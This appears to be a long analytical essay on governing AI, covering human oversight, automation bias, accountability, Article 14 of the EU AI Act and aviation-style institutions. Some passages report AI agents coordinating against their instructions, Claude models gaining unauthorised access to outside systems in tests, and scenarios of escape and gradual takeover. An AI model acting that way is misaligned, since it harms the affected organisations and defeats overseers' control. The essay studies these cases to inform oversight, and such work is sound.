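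Society could be computationally irreducible and still be controllable. A cook can stop a pan of water from boiling without calculating the path of every bubble. A controller usually has to manage only a few variables, and feedback lets it correct errors it didn't predict. The automated car on the ring road removed a traffic wave without predicting what each of the other drivers would do. Unpredictability matters more where the first error may be irreversible or where the controller would notice it too late. Some uses of AI may meet one of these conditions, but that has to be shown for each use and doesn't follow from complexity alone.

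Luhmann's theory doesn't fill the gap either. *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) argues that a data centre or a working neural network is not autopoietic, because people build it, it relies on external inputs, and it can't reproduce its own components. Luhmann's reason for doubting that politicians can steer the economy therefore applies to AI companies and their markets, but not obviously to an AI model. Zönnchen and colleagues note that other theorists disagree and treat ChatGPT as part of a self-producing technological system. They also accept that technology becomes harder to understand as it grows more complex, and that attempts to fix this with more technology can create new instability.

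Belliger and Krieger go further and reject containment as a strategy for autonomous AI. They argue that such an AI can by definition act on its own, and that one with general intelligence "would certainly not let itself be locked up". But an AI that can act on its own can't necessarily escape. Prisoners can act on their own too, and most stay in prison. Whether an AI could escape depends on its abilities and on the barriers around it.

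If the second premise meant that nobody could steer these networks at all, it would also count against process norms, which are worth proposing only if at least some steering works. A parliament that requires hospitals to consult patients before they use AI is already exercising control. Luhmann would expect each hospital to deal with the requirement in its own terms, perhaps by holding a meeting and filing the minutes without changing anything. Defenders of integration could answer that the participants should adopt the norms voluntarily. But the most powerful companies have the least reason to do so, and someone would have to get them to take part.

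### Values in procedures

The third premise is better supported. People disagree about what fairness requires, and the same person may apply the word differently to wages and to queues. Belliger and Krieger add that developers can't escape the problem by training an AI on human feedback, because they still have to decide whose feedback to use. They object similarly to the written constitution that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In 2023, the constitution drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Belliger and Krieger consider its principles too abstract and ambiguous, and doubt that everyone would accept them.

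People who disagree about a value in general can still agree about many particular cases. A clinic doesn't need a theory of the good life to forbid a dangerous combination of drugs. The American program that underestimated how ill Black patients were supports Belliger and Krieger in one respect, since a procedure that gave patients a say might have exposed the unfairness earlier. But critics could recognise the result as unfair only because they already held a substantive value, that equally ill people should have equal access to care.

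Process norms contain such values too. A rule that decision-makers must consider everyone affected is based on the view that everyone affected matters, and somebody has to decide whether this includes animals, future generations or AI. The choice of a voting rule also depends on how much people value protecting each member compared with being able to act. If a committee of three needs unanimity, each member can block a decision that would harm them, but the committee will often fail to act. Requiring only two votes makes it easier to act, but allows two members to make a decision that harms the third.

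Krieger compares his approach to democratic constitutionalism, in which he thinks legitimacy comes from processes rather than outcomes. But many democratic constitutions also protect rights that a majority can't simply vote away. Germany's Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and prohibits any amendment abandoning this principle. Good procedures can also have bad results, as happened when the grid operators followed their agreed response to the oscillations before the Iberian blackout.

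Belliger and Krieger expect their norms to prevent catastrophes as well. They discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. They consider this AI stupid because it lacks knowledge of its context, and think that a rule to take account of all stakeholders would prevent the disaster. This confuses two meanings of "take account of", which can mean knowing what people want or giving weight to it. A chess player takes careful account of the opponent's plans in order to defeat them. An AI could likewise know exactly what people want and disregard it. To make the rule work, developers would have to get the AI to care about the stakeholders, which brings back the problem of giving it values.

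Process norms are still useful. People who disagree about abortion can accept the same election result, and a procedure that allows revision makes it easier to correct mistakes. The fourth premise is more plausible as the claim that people often find it easier to agree on procedures than on outcomes. This version supports using process norms together with substantive limits, but not in place of them.

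### Partners who keep agreements

Belliger and Krieger describe relations between people and autonomous AI with Luhmann's term "double contingency", which means that neither party can know what the other will do and both are aware of this. People develop norms to deal with this uncertainty among themselves, and a new social contract between people and AI might develop similarly.

But people keep agreements for reasons that an AI may not share. Unions and employers compromise because each needs the other and expects to deal with it again. Many people also keep promises because they would feel guilty or fear punishment if they broke them. Belliger and Krieger themselves suggest that a non-biological intelligence would probably not fear death, feel pain or want property. If that is right, it's unclear what such an AI would lose by breaking an agreement. Developers could try to train it to keep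 its word, but this would mean aligning it with a substantive value imposed from outside.

An ability to coordinate doesn't solve the problem either, because AI agents may coordinate with one another. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated among themselves against their instructions.

The balance of power matters as much as motives. Companies can currently retrain their models or switch them off, so their relation to AI is near the control end of Weyer and colleagues' scale. If an AI no longer depended on people for electricity, hardware or permission to act, people would lose both control of it and most of their bargaining power. Coordination is therefore a poor fallback if control fails completely. It works best while each side can still make the other worse off, which is consistent with the idea of the shadow of hierarchy.

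Supporters of integration can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the companies behind AI as the partners. A company needs customers, staff and often a licence, and a court can enforce its contracts. This approach fits the view of AI as a network quite well, and it makes integration sensible for the ordinary use of AI. It helps less with an AI that the company can't control.

### Other conclusions from the limits of control

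Doubts about control can lead to very different advice. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will not be able to control superintelligent AI, and concludes that they should not build it. This resembles Perrow's call to abandon some technologies. Yampolskiy relies partly on undecidability, which does not rule out a cautious checker that rejects any system it cannot prove safe. His conclusion also depends on the premise that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be disastrous. Anyone who accepts both premises has a better reason to stop than to integrate, because process norms don't make a dangerous system safe. But stopping also requires control, because governments would have to restrain developers, including those in rival countries. This would be very hard if Luhmann were right about politics and the economy.

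Jan Kulveit and colleagues worried in 2025 about a slower process, in which no AI ever seizes power. As Chin and colleagues summarise their argument, AI could gradually change the incentives in the economy, culture and the state until they no longer serve human preferences, leaving people unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated and willing to work.

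This possibility is particularly awkward for advocates of integration, since the process could go further the more thoroughly a society integrates AI. Every step might follow an accepted procedure and benefit those who agreed to it. Belliger and Krieger even want a good network to keep "phasing out older, no longer active elements". They surely don't mean that a society should phase out people whose work it no longer needs, but only a substantive commitment to people would rule that out.

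Krieger recognises part of the danger. He expects AI to cause mass unemployment at first, weaken workers' bargaining power and concentrate capital, and he wants new ways of distributing what the economy produces. But he opposes attempts to assert human dominance over AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence, which would require someone to enforce limits on the outcome.

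Chin and colleagues look for a position between controlling every AI system and giving up control. They argue that people mostly care about goals such as a reliable food supply, and that humanity might stay in control of these goals without directly controlling AI. For instance, a city could keep food reserves and several independent suppliers so that it could feed its residents even if the AI that plans deliveries behaved unpredictably. People could also keep every AI system under control and still fail to get what they need, just as a farmer with a great harvest will go hungry if he can't cook.

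This separates two questions that Krieger's phrase "dream of control" combines: whether people can direct each AI system, and whether they can still reach their own goals. The distinction helps most while people have other ways to reach those goals. If AI systems ran the farms, the lorries and the reserves, the city could hardly control its food supply without at least partial control over some of them. Chin and colleagues require the parts of a system to have sufficiently aligned goals, so their position reduces the need to align AI but doesn't remove it.

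The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether control over AI is always desirable. According to Chin and colleagues, he argues that self-control is usually good, while control over others can be seriously wrong, as in slavery. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be bad even if they worked. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control. Nyholm's comparison is strongest if AI systems have interests of their own, or if people come to see them as persons. Either condition would require people to justify their control to those under it, as they already do with children and prisoners. Neither would make control impossible or justify letting an AI harm people, since societies also restrain humans who harm others.

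## What coordination asks of the people who work with AI

Companies that automate a job usually keep someone to watch the machine and take over if it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this can be harder than doing the job by hand. The paper is about chemical plants and flight decks, but most of its argument applies equally to reviewing an AI agent's work.

### The job that automation leaves behind

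Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which tends to include rare and difficult situations.

Watching a machine is poor preparation for taking control when it fails. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing when they take over. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a sudden failure leaves no time for this.

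People are also bad at monitoring. Experiments from the 1940s onwards found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

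*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case of this kind. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who did not understand what was happening in time to save the aircraft.

Bainbridge calls the task of monitoring an automated system "impossible". Companies install a computer because it decides faster and better than people, and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are right. The argument is convincing if the person has to check every step as it happens, but results are often easier to check than the reasoning behind them. An operator in a grid control room can't recalculate an optimal switching plan in a few seconds, but can see whether the voltage is within its limits. Monitoring comes closest to impossible when the result appears too late to be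 of use, as it may with a missed cancer.

Bainbridge also suggests remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. They should also learn general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Machines should fail in obvious ways, and if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work at a pace and by methods that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. When a failure develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. Without one, she thinks the system should not be built if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. It can be hard to persuade a company to adopt these remedies, because operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training.

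### Telling operators where control ends

Most of Bainbridge's remedies are meant to keep the operator in control, but Grote doubts that this is always achievable. Designers who put people first usually reason that because people are responsible for a technical system, they must be able to control it. Grote instead wants to relieve people of some of that responsibility when they can't control the system.

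Designers who start from her premise that systems are only partly controllable have to tell operators, systematically, where their control ends. Beyond that point, responsibility falls on the designers, the operating organisation and the regulators, who chose to build, run or permit a system that nobody has fully mastered.

The Iberian blackout suggests where the boundary of what staff can control might lie, since its last phase was too fast for staff who switched shunt reactors by hand. In a control room built on Grote's premise, staff would be responsible for having enough reactors and power plants ready in advance. They would also be told that if the voltage rises faster than a stated rate, they can't stop it and automatic equipment has to.

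One objection is that this excuses poor design, because a company could avoid the cost of fixing a difficult problem by calling it uncontrollable. Switching Spain's reactors by hand, for example, was a choice, and the expert panel later recommended automating it. Fast voltage surges were beyond the control of the operator's staff, but they could have been controlled on the grid, so the operator would have been wrong to label them "beyond control".

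Grote can reply that her proposal moves responsibility instead of removing it. A designer who declares a large area uncontrollable becomes responsible for everything that happens there, and so has a reason to keep the area small. This defense works only if someone can hold designers accountable. It also helps if someone other than the designer decides where the boundary lies and checks whether an affordable design would have moved it.

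Current practice also allows excuses. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone*, the researcher David Abbink describes how companies automate what they can and leave the end user to handle whatever the system can't. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

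Two difficulties remain for Grote. First, nobody can mark the limits of control completely, because some are discovered only in an accident. Second, operators who are told they can't control a situation may stop trying, although pilots have sometimes rescued aircraft in situations the designers had not foreseen. People who are relieved of blame should therefore still be allowed to act.

### Matching accountability to control

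Grote later developed the idea for AI with Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston, who had earlier worked with Malone on the theory of coordination. *Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) argues that people reduce the risks of AI when what they control matches what they are accountable for. Accountability gives them a reason to use their control to prevent harm.

They count a person as in control if that person understands what is happening, can predict what comes next and can influence it. This is close to Chin and colleagues' idea of being in control. Being accountable means having to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody who can judge it, such as an employer or a court.

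Accountability and control can be mismatched in two ways. A nurse may have to answer for an AI diagnosis that she can neither understand nor change, or a developer may shape the diagnosis without answering to anyone. The two often occur together, because the developer may have passed the accountability on to the nurse.

Grote and colleagues expect control to shift away from users as systems become more adaptive and harder to understand:

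| Type of AI system | Who controls the results | Who should answer for them |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed, or trained with few parameters | Users, if they can understand the system and make the final decision | Users |
| Trained with many parameters, then frozen | Users in part at best, and developers in part, by limiting how people may use the system | Developers |
| A deep neural network that keeps learning in use | Developers in part, through intense testing and monitoring | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers lack even partial control |

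The last entry makes senior managers answerable for the decision to build a system that none of the company's engineers understand. If people answered only for what they controlled, a company could escape accountability by building such a system. Holding senior managers responsible also gives them a reason to slow down or pay for more testing.

Accountability can also affect which system people choose. Grote and colleagues describe an Amazon competition to build chatbots that could hold engaging conversations. The teams relied mostly on scripted rules instead of large language models because rules made it easier to keep the conversations socially acceptable. In another case, researchers and a public health agency developed a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultations, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over slightly more accurate but more complex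 ones.

The table fits current language models less well. Most are deep neural networks that stay frozen between updates, so they belong in the middle row, but freezing a network does not make it understandable. An agent that keeps notes and uses tools can also change its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. How well developers can predict a particular system is probably a better question than whether it is still learning.

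Users and developers also depend on each other. Developers need data from users to correct a bias, for example, and users need explanations from developers. Grote and colleagues therefore want them to negotiate who controls what over the whole life of a system. The negotiation goes better when they look for joint gains than when everyone tries to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. A developer who makes a system more transparent, for instance, gives up some secrecy, but its customers make fewer mistakes and have less reason to sue. This is an example of governance that combines control and coordination, because users and developers coordinate how control is distributed.

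The weakest point is whether powerful companies will negotiate like this. Grote and colleagues mention that Tesla frustrated American regulators who wanted to know exactly how its Autopilot worked. They hope a shared norm of accountability will persuade even strong companies, and add that regulators can help build one. Other researchers have yet to test the six propositions of their theory, and the one about negotiation seems the most likely to fail without outside pressure.

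### Three roles in a grid control room

What people can reasonably answer for also depends on their role alongside the AI. Suppose a power grid company buys an AI system that forecasts voltage and can switch reactors. The company could have the person in the control room supervise the AI, work with it as a teammate, or make the decisions and use the AI only for information.

**Supervisor.** Tsamados and colleagues describe the supervisor's work as planning a task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. They consider this role poorly suited to today's large general-purpose models, which work too fast for people to follow, behave unpredictably and often fail to detect when a task exceeds their abilities. Supervising older automation also caused problems. After the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on friendly forces, the Army found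 that its operators commonly lost track of what was in the air, that its procedures for autonomous operation were unclear and that it lacked proper training standards.

Tsamados and colleagues prefer to treat the AI as a member of a team in which tasks can pass from one member to another. They set four requirements: a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, good two-way communication, commitment to announced actions, and conventions that develop through working together. These overlap heavily with what Klein, Woods and colleagues require for joint activity, including common ground.

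*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) supports collaboration for a different reason. In most models of automation, one person supervises one machine, but emergency services and armed forces rely on many teams whose members move in and out of each other's roles. A fixed division of labour soon stops suiting the situation when events keep departing from the plan. The paper doesn't conclude from this that machines are like human colleagues.

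But the evidence for teaming is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of which used simulated tasks in a laboratory, and note that such studies tend to be short. They also admit that a shared picture is especially hard to achieve with large models. Familiarity should make a teammate more predictable, as they say, but it could also make people less inclined to check its work.

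**Decision-maker.** In *AI: Putting Humans into Control*, Flach (2024) compares AI to a telescope or microscope and rejects the autopilot as a model for complex work. AI should find patterns in the data that people could not otherwise perceive, and so improve their decisions. Used this way, it could show operators problems like the gap in reactive power that Spain's grid operator couldn't see in real time before the blackout.

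But an AI display also filters out information. The University of York warns that human control may be an illusion if everything a person knows about a decision comes from the system that proposes it, because they may just click "OK". Bainbridge also worried that if a display lets operators take in information without having to think about it, they may learn little about the process behind it.

For the person in the control room, the roles would differ roughly like this:

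| Role | What they must know | What they must be able to stop | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of an AI that switches reactors by itself | The AI's goal, its known weaknesses and how to switch by hand | The AI's switching, with simpler equipment taking over | Responding to alarms that leave time for a response |
| Teammate of an AI that announces its next steps | The AI's current plan, and what it may not know, such as where repair crews are working | Any announced step before it happens | What they tell the AI, and the steps they approve or take over |
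| Decision-maker with AI forecasts | The grid itself, and a second source to check the forecasts against | Any switching, since it needs their order | Their decisions, but not a false forecast they had no means of detecting |

The developers would still answer for how the AI works, and the company for training, staffing and the choice of role.

None of these roles would have let a person stop the voltage surge in its last minute, so the company could choose the role according to the time available. Hours ahead, the operator can decide which power plants to schedule, using forecasts from the AI. With ten minutes left, the operator and the AI can agree on which reactors to connect. In the last seconds, equipment that engineers have already tested has to act alone, and its designers have to be responsible for what it does. Changing roles is itself risky, because an operator who has just been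 discussing a plan may not notice that the equipment now acts without approval. The control room would need a clear signal for each change.

### Whether human review catches AI errors

Experiments give some idea of how much a reviewer adds, though most were done in medicine rather than in control rooms. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

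Explanations may not help much either. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, these images raised accuracy by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

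People also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on diagnostic cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, again a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who could have used its answers gained very little from them.

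The broadest comparison comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 2024. They expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The average hides an important difference:

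- Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- Where the AI alone was better than people, adding a person made the result worse, by 0.54.

A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This complicates human oversight, because as AI improves, more tasks move into the second group. A reviewer is then most likely to help if they know something the AI doesn't, such as where a repair crew is.

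How a hospital divides the work between AI and radiologists also matters. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms. The trial shows that a hospital can use AI to direct radiologists' limited time and get better results than with the usual procedure, but it can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because it didn't test AI alone.

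These studies mostly used older AI systems and measured average accuracy on tasks with known answers. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, or about an AI agent that tries to mislead its reviewer. They still give good reason not to count a reviewer as a safeguard until someone has measured what the reviewer catches. A company could measure this by inserting known errors into the work and recording how many its reviewers find. Bainbridge warned that artificial computer failures would undermine operators' trust, so the company should tell reviewers about the practice and reveal each planted error afterwards.

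### Meaningful human control and Article 14

If a person's presence does not guarantee control, the law needs a more demanding standard, which many researchers and diplomats call meaningful human control. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, trace the term to the debate about autonomous weapons. To distinguish meaningful control from merely effective control, they compare a drug dealer who controls an attack dog perfectly well with a police officer whose control of a well-trained dog is also socially and ethically acceptable.

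Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues ask how people can be morally responsible for systems that learn and act without their direct control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person does not have to operate the system. For the last seconds of a voltage surge, it could be the engineer who designed the automatic protection.

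This makes meaningful human control partly compatible with Grote's premise. Operators can lack control as long as somebody else understands the system well enough to answer for it. If nobody does, Grote would still assign the responsibility, but the system would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test. That seems a good reason not to use it for anything dangerous. Tsamados and colleagues complain that meaningful human control offers little practical guidance. For instance, it doesn't specify how much training an operator needs or how predictable a system must be.

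Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more concrete. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
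- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino likewise argues that accountability depends on the duties of both developers and the organisations that use their systems. This division of duties fits Grote and colleagues' theory quite well, since it doesn't leave them all to the person overseeing the system.

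Some of the requirements are easier to write down than to meet. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to think that knowing about over-reliance, or getting an explanation, is enough to prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A stop button also has to leave the system in a safe state. A power grid, for example, still needs voltage control after someone switches off the AI, so a simpler system has to be ready to take over.

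Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty to train staff, so companies now have to support their employees' understanding of AI instead of ensuring that it is sufficient.

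Whether Article 14 would cover the AI in the grid control room depends on the AI's stated purpose. In electricity supply, the AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the 2026 regulation, a system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely to assist users or optimise performance. An AI that switches reactors to prevent dangerous voltages would probably qualify. A display that only forecasts the voltage might count as user assistance and fall outside Article 14, even though an operator who trusts a false forecast could disconnect reactors that the grid will soon need.

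## What coordination asks of institutions

A power company can assign roles in its own control room, but it can't decide how another company's AI will behave, who pays if the two systems clash, or who may switch the other system off. Settling these questions requires institutions. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) define institutions as social rules, written or customary, that enable and limit how people interact. They add that AI systems also contain technical rules, which regulate how artificial agents interact. Aviation has had decades to develop both social and technical rules.

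### Three levels of European air traffic control

Weyer and colleagues divide the governance of infrastructure such as aviation or power grids into three levels. At the top, governments, companies and other interested groups negotiate what they want. In the middle, regulators and specialised bodies turn the agreement into rules for the sector. At the bottom, controllers and operators run the system from minute to minute. Parties on the same level mostly coordinate with each other, while each level mostly controls the one below and receives information from it.

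By the late 1990s, Europe's airspace was divided along national borders and had too little spare capacity for the traffic planners expected. Politicians received data on growing delays, and in 2004, after long negotiations, they and the other parties agreed to create a "Single European Sky". Eurocontrol, an existing international organisation, would coordinate air traffic control centrally, and 41 national control sectors would merge into nine larger blocks.

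The plan then stalled at the middle level. Governments, air navigation companies, equipment makers, trade unions and the military disagreed about how to redraw the airspace, and by 2014 researchers described the result as gridlock. In 2017 the European Court of Auditors still found the airspace fragmented. A reform the European Commission proposed in 2013 became law only in 2024.

While the negotiators disagreed for years, aircraft kept flying safely because controllers went on separating them under the existing rules. According to Weyer and colleagues, pilots were gaining more freedom to plan their own routes while controllers only monitored them, but pilots still had to obey strict central control near airports. If each day's safety had depended on a deal about the blocks, the deadlock would have stopped flights or caused collisions. Coordination at the top also depends on control below,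 since an agreement to unify the airspace has no effect until someone makes the national providers comply.

The European case doesn't quite fit Weyer and colleagues' claim that all three levels have to work at the same time. The middle level performed badly for more than a decade, and the system kept working, though with delays and longer routes.

### Controls before and during operation

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) also uses three layers: governance, the management of individual systems, and the tasks and technology themselves. It adds a distinction between controls used while designing a system, such as standards and hazard analysis, and controls used while running it, such as monitoring and emergency drills.

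One example is the shortage of protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. At the governance layer, the US government first rejected masks made to a Chinese standard and then accepted them. At the management layer, some stockpiles had run down, and emergency supply contracts failed because foreign suppliers or their governments put their own countries first. Hospital staff reused masks. Improvisation filled part of the gap, as factories switched production, universities donated equipment, and one senior doctor inspected a shipment in person and made sure that federal officials didn't seize it.

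The framework is so far better at describing failures than at predicting them, because it doesn't specify exactly how its elements affect one another. But it explains why AI agents are hard to regulate in advance. McDermid and colleagues point out that when a system forms without anyone designing it as a whole, only the controls for a running system are available. If one company's shopping agents begin negotiating with another company's pricing agents, nobody has tested the combination, even if each company has tested its own product. Before anyone can apply controls to the new system, somebody has to notice that it exists, and the framework leaves open who that should be.

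### Many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called governance polycentric if it has several centres of decision-making that are formally independent but take account of one another. Her research on American police in the 1970s found that small and medium-sized departments patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while crime laboratories and training worked better on a larger scale. The best size for an authority therefore depends on its task.

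In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, fisheries or irrigation systems for generations with others that had ruined theirs. The successful ones tended to meet these conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource, and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and most people affected by them can help to change them.
- Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise with repeated offences.
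- The users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts their right to organise.
- If the resource is large, smaller organisations sit inside larger ones.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed farmers to send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. Anyone could check compliance by counting cows. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found Ostrom's conditions well supported overall.

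AI currently meets few of Ostrom's conditions. People can copy a model whose weights are public, so there is no clear boundary around who uses it. The companies hold most of the information that a monitor would need, and many of the people a model could harm have no part in making its rules. The villagers Ostrom studied negotiated their rules but enforced them with monitors and fines, which is a form of control, so her work doesn't support the idea that only coordination is possible.

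### Law and prices as distributed control

Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, argues that societies already have a kind of control that nobody exercises alone. He distinguishes three orders of control. In the first, a person or machine keeps itself on course, as a homing missile does. In the second, many independent actors depend on one another, and their dealings produce laws, prices, languages and institutions that constrain them all. The third is public policy, in which people act together to change the results of the other two.

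Mueller's second order is largely what Weyer and colleagues call coordination. A price can make thousands of companies use less copper without anyone ordering them to, but the result isn't necessarily one that anyone chose. His argument does correct the impression that AI arrives in a world without rules. A company that deploys an AI agent already has to deal with contracts, competitors, insurers and courts.

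Mueller also dismisses the fear that AI itself could get out of control. He writes that machines have an on-off switch and no values or purposes of their own, and that people set their objectives. But a switch only helps if someone knows there is a reason to use it. In January 2026 one of Anthropic's models broke into another organisation's computer system during a test, and the company didn't discover this until August. Mueller could fairly answer that people had set up the test wrongly, but people can lose control through their own mistakes whether or not the machine has a purpose.

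### What aviation has that AI needs

Coordination among AI systems and their owners would need at least seven things that aviation already has:

| Level | What coordination needs | How aviation provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | A rule for conflicting instructions | Pilots follow the collision warning system, even against a controller |
| Operation | Identities and a common language | Aircraft have call signs and transponder codes, and crews use standard phrases |
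| Regulation | Authority to halt a system | Regulators can ground a type of aircraft |
| Regulation | Incident reports | Airlines must report incidents, and independent investigators look for the causes |
| Regulation | Liability | A treaty makes airlines pay compensation for injured passengers |
| Regulation | Independent review | Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers |
| Negotiation | A procedure for revising rules | The International Civil Aviation Organization amends its standards, as it did after the Überlingen collision |

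**Identities and a common language** are developing fastest. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different suppliers exchange messages and tasks. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. An agent that uses Agent2Agent publishes a "card" listing its abilities, address and login method. The card can also name the agent's provider, but this does not prove that the provider will take responsibility for what the agent does. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST began work on how to identify and authorise agents.

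**Rules of precedence** exist mostly inside single products. OpenAI trains its models to put the company's own rules above those of a business customer, and the customer's above the user's. Such rules don't settle disagreements between agents with different owners. Suppose a grid operator's agent asks a factory to use less power, while the factory's agent has orders to keep a furnace hot. A shared protocol lets the two agents discover the conflict but doesn't determine which one gives way. The answer depends on the danger to the grid and the furnace, so an energy regulator is probably better placed to write the rule than a general AI standards body.

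**Authority to halt** a system that nobody owns can exist if everyone in it has to go through the same control point. During the 2010 Flash Crash, the futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds in the contract at the centre of the crash, and prices then began to recover. American stock exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day. AI agents on the open internet have no such control point, although cloud companies and payment networks can each cut off some of them.

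Governments can also act against the developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The United States may move in the other direction. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would make it very hard for the government to block a model. Calvin also objects that the company dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

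### Reporting incidents and paying for harm

California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU also requires developers of such models to report serious incidents.

A deadline that starts when an incident is discovered is of little use if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the model to the internet. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, which was seven months old, was in transcripts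 that the search had missed and that staff came across only while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

While preparing for an outside review, the company found an incident that its first search had missed. This suggests that reporting laws should require companies to search for incidents, and that somebody else should check how well they searched. A permanent investigator, like the German agency that examined the Überlingen collision, would also help, because a company has an interest in how people interpret its mistakes. Calvin criticises Anthropic for telling Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement Anthropic later withdrew.

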